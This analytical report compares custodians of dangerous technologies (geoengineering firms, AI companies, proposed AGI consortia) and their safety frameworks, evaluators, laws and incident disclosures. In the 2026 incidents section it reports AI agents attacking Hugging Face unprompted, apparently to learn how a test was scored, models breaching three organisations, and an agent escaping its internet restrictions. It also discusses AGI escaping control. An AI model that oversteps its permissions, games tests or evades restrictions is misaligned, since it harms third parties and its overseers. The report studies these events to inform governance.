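Governments have not decided who, if anyone, should control solar geoengineering. The best-known method would put reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. One country or company could change the weather everywhere. Stopping might also be dangerous. If a custodian cooled the planet for decades and then stopped because it went bankrupt or lost a war, the warming it had masked would return quickly, an effect known as termination shock. A custodian would therefore have to be able to hold back now and, if it ever began, to keep going for generations.

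Stardust Solutions is the best-funded private firm in solar geoengineering. Two former Israeli government physicists and a colleague founded it in 2023, and it has raised $75 million, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It hopes to sell governments particles and the means to spread and monitor them. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told Marcus in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that it would be irresponsible not to do the research now, because governments might need the technology in ten years and find that nobody has finished it.

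Critics object to the profit motive and the secrecy. By April 2026 Stardust had still not revealed what its particles were made of, though Yedvab promised to do so within months, according to Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026). He also said the company would do no field tests until there were specific rules for them. That is hard to reconcile with IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026), which had reported nine days earlier that outdoor experiments could begin that same month. Even under Yedvab's promise, Stardust would judge which rules are good enough, and its investors will see a return only if somebody eventually buys the system.

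The British government's research agency, ARIA, has no product to sell and does not fund deployment. OKDiario's *The sky could become a climate shield* reports that the agency is spending £56.8 million on 22 teams, some of which study ethics and governance. One team wants to spray seawater to brighten clouds, but it will not do so outdoors until 2028 at the earliest, and then only after legal and environmental reviews. ARIA argues that governments need evidence on whether any of these methods could be safe and governable.

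Hundreds of researchers have signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). But the mood may be changing. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, though they remained divided over money, governance and deployment.

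The nearest thing to an international ban on geoengineering is a 2010 decision under the United Nations biodiversity treaty. It asks governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is enough science to justify it and the risks have been considered. C&EN's *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering* explains that the decision exempts small studies in controlled settings. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation, welcomed the decision because it did not want small groups of scientists writing their own voluntary rules, which 175 people had met at Asilomar to discuss earlier that year. Bart Gordon, who chaired the US House science committee, warned that a ban on research would leave governments ignorant of their options.

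The treaty's 196 parties reaffirmed the decision in November 2024, as La Jornada's *Clima y biodiversidad* (2024) reports, but it has no inspectors or penalties. Stardust has its headquarters in Israel, which is a party to the treaty, but is registered in the United States, which is not. The parties met again in October 2026 and will next meet in 2028, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*, whose summary of the outcome does not mention geoengineering.

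The United Nations Environment Programme concluded in September 2026 that the evidence did not support solar geoengineering as a response to climate change, according to Mathur (2026) in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*. The European Union is offering €35 million for research, including work on how to detect a secret or unauthorised attempt and trace its source. Kushnir (2026) argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could themselves help scientists build the measuring tools needed for any decision.

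So far, opponents have stopped experiments mainly through local objections. Harvard researchers gave up a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Saami people and others. Officials in Alameda, California, shut down a sea-salt experiment in 2024. In each case somebody controlled the site and could refuse permission, but nobody has that power over the stratosphere.

### Conditions for stopping

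A custodian that thinks only of its own interests should stop if

B + q·L < D

Here B is the benefit it gives up, q is the chance that a rival carries on, L is what it would lose by facing that rival without the technology, and D is the cost and danger that stopping would remove.

For Nixon, B was small, and L was small because he had nuclear weapons, so stopping made sense even if q was close to 1. At Los Alamos in late 1944, q·L had fallen sharply, at least for Germany, but B was large because the weapon might end the war with Japan. For Berg's colleagues, everything on the left was small because the pause was short and their competitors had joined it. Confidence about rivals therefore matters most when the technology is valuable and the custodian has no other protection against a rival that has it, as was the case for Stalin in 1946, when he did not stop.

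D depends on how much of the work the decision-maker controls. An American president could end the American weapons programme, while a funder or a single company can remove only its own share of the danger. In the race model, with e = 1 and no team knowing anyone's capability, the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to 75 per cent if one of five teams leaves. An AI company that pauses its own training, as some did in 2026, likewise reduces the danger only slightly unless its rivals pause too.

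Low expected value seems to have been the most important condition in these cases, which is discouraging for technologies that people expect to be extremely useful. But the sample is small, and historians more easily notice programmes that were stopped than those that were never started.

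## How AI companies have performed as custodians

Private firms, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, hold most frontier AI. It is easiest to stop developing a technology when it seems to have little value, but investors expect frontier AI to be enormously valuable, and several companies are close enough to overtake one another.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

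AI companies themselves supply part of the case for treating frontier AI as a high-hazard technology. OpenAI's leaders once wrote that the systems they worried about would have "power beyond any technology yet created", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is most worried about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No AI accident has come close to that, and people who sell AI may overrate its power, but a company that publishes such a forecast can hardly claim later that nobody saw the danger.

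Inspectors knew something was wrong at NUMEC because uranium was missing. Copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, creates no such shortage because the original remains intact. Everyone who holds a copy becomes another custodian. Some companies deliberately publish their weights and cannot recall them afterwards.

AI companies also sell access to the hazard itself. A reactor owner sells electricity and keeps the fuel, but an AI company lets millions of strangers use its model and relies on safeguards to block dangerous requests. One advantage is that small failures are common and engineers can study them. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Trial and error should therefore work better for AI than it did for reactors, as long as the worst failures resemble the small ones.

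Private firms built frontier AI first. In nuclear power, the American government had its own reactors and laboratories before it licensed a private plant, so it had experts who did not work for the industry. Most people who understand frontier AI work for the companies that make it, so a new regulator would depend on those companies much as Japanese nuclear officials depended on TEPCO's calculations. There is also no comparable state AI programme, so the companies' record cannot show whether a government would have done better.

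### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

The leading developers publish safety frameworks setting out the safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, defended publishing these frameworks early, with little justification for their contents, and revising them often. Nuclear plant operators carry out long and rigorous risk assessments, but he thought that research of that quality could easily take decades for AI. He suggested that critics look less at a framework's rigour than at how often the company revises it and whether the company settles the questions the framework leaves open.

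A company can drop its own safety rules as well as improve them. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect in February 2026 removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leader in the race model behaves the same way, taking only as much care over safety as its lead allows.

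The change has a reasonable defence, since a company that stops alone removes only its own share of the danger. But the original pledge was valuable because it would have applied when stopping would have hurt the company. The new one is weakest when rivals are close, which is also when the pressure to cut back on safety is greatest.

Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks of its models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds that such reports from Anthropic and OpenAI are more than publicity, because they often contain things that embarrass the companies. He doubts that a law could specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's AI law and another for its own use. Amodei has admitted the basic weakness of the reports: "We are still the ones choosing what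 to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei responded by promising in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as Anthropic's staff, and OpenAI made the same commitment. The next month, Anthropic gave company computers, office space and access to its internal systems to six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

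METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. The company can remove information in narrow categories it defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). This arrangement is much more open than that of INPO, whose reports on nuclear plants stay private. Other evaluators of Anthropic have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval.

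The arrangement has already produced a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling on its industry to slow down. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

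Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but he points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Suppose a problem shows up in three internal documents and the evaluators have time to read a random tenth of all documents. Their chance of seeing at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Good evaluators could improve on random selection only if they knew where to look.

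The evaluators' independence is also limited. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and both had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because facts that bear on a model's risks can also be trade secrets. Anthropic has given up most of its power to overrule METR's findings, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could still end it.

### The White House accord

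On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The document fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of control:

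- controls during training and use that watch for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and sees that the company fixes any faults

Requiring a board committee to read an outsider's report on safety is sensible on paper, and might have helped Boeing or TEPCO. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

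At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first board committee meeting by the same date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These dates at least let outsiders see which companies miss them. The previous administration also collected voluntary promises, and the White House's *Fact Sheet Biden Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced one more in July 2024.

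Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government has considered giving the accord legal force. Congress has not passed such a law, but Stanton (2026) expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Laws with penalties

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois also has binding rules. Neither California nor New York requires a licence to train or release a model, whereas a power company has needed one for a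 reactor since 1954.

The European Union has more power. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and can restrict a model's availability in the European market or have it withdrawn. But a company can train and use a model in America without selling it in Europe.

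| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Publish its findings |
| Auditor under the accord | The company | Report to the company's board |
| California's law | The state | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Union | Fine the company or take a model off the European market |

None of these checkers can halt training in the United States the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a reactor. Amodei wants Congress to create that power. In November he proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models and that officials be able to block their training and release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. He also wants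 states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A White House proposal would instead override state AI laws and create no new regulator (AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026)).

Rules for internal use matter because a model can do harm before any customer has it, as in the best-known accident of 2026, which happened during a test.

### How the 2026 incidents came out

In July 2026, while taking a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

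Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The delay looks more like a failure to notice than a cover-up, but it is still worrying that OpenAI learned it had caused an accident only after the victim knew about it.

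Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September OpenAI reported that an agent had got past the restrictions on its internet access during training.

| Incident | First public account | Delay |
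|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days |
| | Reports by OpenAI and outside investigators, 26 August | About 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agent gets past internet restrictions, 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | Up to 5 days |

The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. In another case that year, agents reached systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

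These delays are short compared with the decades for which TEPCO and the Soviet government hid their accidents. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish their own reports, whereas the experts who first reviewed Chernobyl had only the Soviet account. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, because the victim had already announced it. Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself, which is better evidence of willingness to report, though it did so just after a rival's accident had drawn attention to the problem.

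The law gives companies only a weak reason to report. If a company had a 50 per cent chance of being caught and fined $1 million for not reporting, the fine alone would justify reporting only if reporting cost less than $500,000. Lost trust and lawsuits probably matter more to these companies than the fine.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. The state will publish only a yearly summary that does not name companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, names plants and publishes reports even on shutdowns that injured nobody.

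### Pauses that outsiders cannot check

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. In September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

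Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. The company wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

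Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

Critics doubt that the pause means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Investors did not seem to mind the pause. The company's shares, which it had listed on 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although a stock index was adding the company that day, which meant some funds had to buy the shares.

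The best outside evidence for the delay comes from the rules on what companies can tell investors. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors in a document that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed. American law currently protects investors from false claims about a safety pause better than it protects the people an accident might harm.

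Anthropic is also trying out a rule for what Amodei calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research may continue, and Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, to give people time to study the new model.

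OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. A model reads a text and gives a probability p to each word that actually comes next. Over N words, its perplexity is

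exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each of them one in four has a perplexity of 4. Because better models have lower perplexity, a shared limit would set a minimum, and developers would need more safeguards to go below it.

A reactor's licence similarly sets a maximum power, but inspectors can check how much power the reactor produces. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because the company calculates them with internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). A company could meet the limit and still make its model much more capable through such techniques.

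Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). This is a real problem, but an agreement that nobody can verify would leave OpenAI no better informed. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support, which is another argument for putting any limits into law.

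### Who would pay for an AI disaster

No American federal law makes AI developers insure against a catastrophe, and they have no shared fund like the one that reactor owners would pay into. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.15 per cent of a $200 billion loss, which is at the low end of the damage Amodei fears.

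The largest developers can pay for ordinary harm. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Its share sale in November 2026 raised $81 billion. If victims of a $300 billion disaster could collect only that $81 billion, then in Shavell's model the company would take account of just 27 cents of each dollar of expected harm. Much of the rest of its value depends on investors' confidence, which would probably not survive such a disaster.

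For now, victims would have to rely on the general law of negligence. Amodei wants to keep it, and argues that a company should be liable if it fails to take reasonable care, even if it has obeyed every AI regulation. Shavell's work partly supports him, because a negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. But a court has to decide what reasonable care is, and the AI industry has no settled standard for it to use because companies keep revising their safety frameworks. Amodei would also divide responsibility according to fault. An American reactor owner bears all of it, but under his approach an AI company could argue that a customer who misused its model should bear much of the blame.

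The government's AI task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several of these companies. Thezvi agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but is not enough by itself to ensure safety.

### The companies' defence and the nuclear record

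Amodei argues for letting a company like his build frontier AI because it can set an example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. OpenAI's quick promise to accept embedded evaluators is an example of one company matching another. OpenAI makes a different argument, that power over AI should not end up with a few companies, governments or individuals (*Built for broad benefit*).

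Thezvi replies that Anthropic also speeds up the field by competing, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates AI, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The record supports both of Amodei's points. The companies have copied some good practices from one another, but Anthropic's weaker pledge on pausing shows that competition can also weaken them.

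Early nuclear operators set a low standard for openness. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, a British state plant that made plutonium for weapons, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. The authorities banned the sale of local milk within days, so the public knew about the accident. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report on its causes, partly because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States. The government released the report only in 1988, whereas the public had a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack in about six weeks.

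Supervision of early private reactors was stronger than supervision of AI companies is now, though far from perfect. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's outside experts advised that they did not know enough to be sure a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Commission gave the company a construction permit anyway and initially refused to publish the advice. Part of the core melted in 1966, without endangering the public. But the company had needed both the permit and a later operating licence, and the Commission could have refused either. An American AI company that receives similar advice from its evaluators can legally go ahead without anyone's permission.

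AI companies resemble the old weapons plants in largely judging their own safety, although they tell the public far more. They have also been more willing to stop than the leaders of the Manhattan Project were. But their openness has so far required fairly little sacrifice, since no incident has killed anyone or lost them a large share of their business. Macmillan hid the Windscale report because he had something valuable to lose, and no AI company has yet had to disclose an accident that threatened its future.

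## Who should build AGI: company, state or international project

Several AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. Like any custodian, whoever held it would need to guard it, report accidents and stop when necessary. But AGI could help its custodian escape everyone else's control. This makes it much harder for a custodian to pass the last of the seven tests, which is whether it answers to those it could harm.

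Running a reactor well gives its owner no power over the regulator. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) warns in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that AGI might help a small group seize power by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work.

AGI could also replace the people who usually expose a bad custodian, such as the inspector who revealed TEPCO's false records. Suppose each employee who knows about an abuse has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If 1,000 employees know, exposure is almost certain. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

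### Four models

Bostrom wants companies to keep building AGI, with people and governments worldwide able to buy shares and the host government setting the safety rules. He calls this open global investment. It could involve several companies, as now, or one that the government helps to get ahead, for example by restricting its rivals' access to chips. Any foreign country could own up to perhaps 20 per cent of that company, and the host government would promise not to nationalise it.

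His three main reasons are that property law is old and well tested, that foreign rivals who own part of a project have less reason to race against it or sabotage it, and that the companies already exist. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 moved the industry a little closer to his model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could protect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from foreign spies or be trusted to command it. The project he imagined might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with a large defence contractor and need not involve formal nationalisation.

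Other people want governments to build AGI together in a laboratory like CERN, where each member state has one vote on the governing council and larger economies pay more. Bostrom accepts that this could be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to other great powers. He worries most that its secrets would be stolen, because the staff would come from many countries. CERN has few secrets to steal, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results. He also doubts that such a laboratory could keep up with companies.

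William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose a more commercial partnership in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Intelsat was the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

| Model | Owner | Who builds the AI | Who can stop it |
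|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | The company | The company or its host government |
| National project | One government | Its own staff or contractors | That government |
| CERN for AGI | Member states together | The laboratory's staff | The member states' council |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states, in proportion to what they invest | Companies under contract | Member states, by weighted vote |

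### How Intelsat shared control

In the early 1960s the American government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space, and it was ahead in communications satellites. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. Officials disagreed about who should own a satellite system. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it expected legislation to take longer. The State Department wanted public ownership so that diplomats could do the negotiating, and the Justice Department disliked the idea of a private monopoly.

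Congress compromised in 1962 by creating COMSAT, a private company for which the President appointed three of the fifteen directors. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat to own the satellites, and COMSAT managed it. Members put in capital, paid to use the system and earned a return. COMSAT hired other companies to develop the technology.

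Votes depended on expected use. The United States had 60.1 per cent at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent later. It could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

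Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. To reach agreement quickly in 1964, the United States had promised to renegotiate the terms. Under the new terms, which took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40 per cent and COMSAT gradually gave up management. The Soviet Union had started a rival system by then, but it stayed small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after cheaper competitors had appeared and the Cold War had ended.

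The satellite example is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology with allies. It is weaker evidence about dangerous technology, because a satellite failure would not have killed many people and armed forces built their own systems.

### A consortium for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives. He thinks a coalition of democracies would make it harder for any one country to become a dictatorship with the help of AI. A project without close rivals would also be freer to slow down at dangerous moments. He considers a United Nations project less feasible and more likely to deadlock in the Security Council. His main doubts concern bureaucracy, the novelty of the arrangement, and whether it would concentrate power more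 than well-regulated companies would.

His plan has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Other countries that stopped such training would receive shares, cheap access to the AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

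The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a system or choosing its basic values would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

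The second of those conditions, the need for five other founders, could become the only restraint on the United States. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or about 68 per cent, which is enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the US vote at 52 per cent.

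In addition to votes, MacAskill proposes that half of the data centres be outside the United States and that every founding government have access to switches that could turn the project's data centres off. The model's weights would be encrypted and split between the founders, and decrypting them would require the consent of six founders. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for a company, whose data centres would run only while at least N of M countries kept sending them a signed message. Any M − N + 1 countries could therefore stop the data centres by not sending the message. For example, if at least four of nine countries had to send it, any six could stop them.

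These devices are meant to stop a government from ignoring a vote about something it physically holds. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer might copy them then, unless the hardware prevents it. A government with a copy could keep running the model in its own data centres despite the vote.

The timing of the renegotiation is a harder problem. MacAskill would have members agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. In 1973 the United States still needed other countries to use Intelsat and build ground stations. Five years after AGI, it might need its partners much less than when it signed the treaty, so the other founders would be wise to settle the permanent terms in writing at the start.

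### Two vetoes

Bostrom's main argument about control is that, in his model, either the company or the government that regulates it could stop a system from being built or released. In a national project, only the government has to agree.

Suppose a company and the government would each wrongly approve 30 per cent of dangerous systems. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent would pass both reviews. But if officials rely on the company's own tests, the figure could be close to 30 per cent.

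Other parts of the plan could weaken the government's veto. Bostrom hopes that politicians and other powerful people will buy shares, because they will then oppose any attempt to seize the company. But shareholders may also oppose shutting down the company's most profitable system. In the version with a single company, the government would also promote the company it regulates, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the nuclear industry. The host government would need to bar officials who regulate AGI from owning shares, and Congress might have to accept the same rule.

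Critics also object that the model would reward founders and early investors for taking risks with everyone's lives. Bostrom has replied that governments could tax very large gains, but that it would be wrong to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules. Another objection is that no American promise to leave a company alone can bind a later president. Bostrom points out that foreigners still buy American assets in large quantities, which suggests that they trust American property law more than other American commitments.

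Some critics say the plan does nothing about an AI that tries to take over by itself. He answers that all the governance models share this danger, and that his at least gives two organisations a chance to prevent it. This does not satisfy critics who want to stop AGI altogether, and he accepts that his plan is not meant to do that.

### Does owning shares mean having influence?

People often assume that a government project would be more democratic than a company. Bostrom disputes this with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. Line up everyone in the world from the smallest holding to the largest, and plot the share of the total that belongs to the people counted so far. If B is the area under that curve, then

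G = 1 − 2B

G is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 if one person holds everything.

For an American government project, Bostrom assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. The curve therefore stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B = 0.021 and G = 0.958, or about 0.96.

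The Gini coefficient for the world's wealth is about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general, so one estimate puts the coefficient for share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. On this measure, a company with shareholders worldwide is slightly more equal than a project owned by one country.

But the measure is a poor guide to control. Suppose one person owns 51 per cent of a company and everyone else in the world owns an equal part of the rest. The curve reaches only 0.49 before the last person, so B is about 0.245 and G is 0.51. By this measure, ownership is far more equal than in either of Bostrom's cases, yet that one person can win every vote.

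Bostrom's own example of share classes has the same difficulty. Ordinary shares would carry one vote each, and special shares, which might go to founders, would carry 1,000. If only 1 per cent of the shares were special, they would carry 91 per cent of the votes. Big investment funds also vote on behalf of their customers. Bostrom compares the funds to elected representatives, but voters can remove a politician more easily than savers can change how a fund votes.

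The calculation should also include the host government's veto. If the veto and the shareholders' votes each counted for half of all influence, the combined figure could be as high as 0.94, which is hardly better than the 0.96 for a national project. But 0.96 is too low for a national project, because ordinary Americans would not have equal influence over it. Very few members of Congress even knew about the Manhattan Project, for example.

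Bostrom is right that a project controlled by one government would leave out most of humanity. But his figures are better evidence of who would share the profits than of who would be in charge. Even on profits, he acknowledges that most of the tax would go to the host country.

### Would one Western project be safer?

A national project, or an international one modelled on Intelsat, would probably replace several Western AGI developers with one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, but calls the question very uncertain.

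With no Western competitors, a single project would have less reason to cut corners. It would also lose some useful pressure, since companies examine one another's systems and sometimes compete to look responsible. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal Western work. A bigger American lead would leave more time for safety, but a project that politicians founded to beat China might find it hard to pause. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when its German rival turned out to be far behind.

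The effect on theft is similarly unclear. If three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Merging them would make theft less likely if the single project's risk stayed below 27 per cent. Government protection would lower that risk, but spies would concentrate on the project, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect.

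Forethought's main concern is that a monopoly could concentrate power. It could keep its best systems to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs to survive. Fewer outside experts would also be able to detect whether a monopoly's AI had a secret loyalty, meaning that someone had trained it to serve one person or group without its other users knowing.

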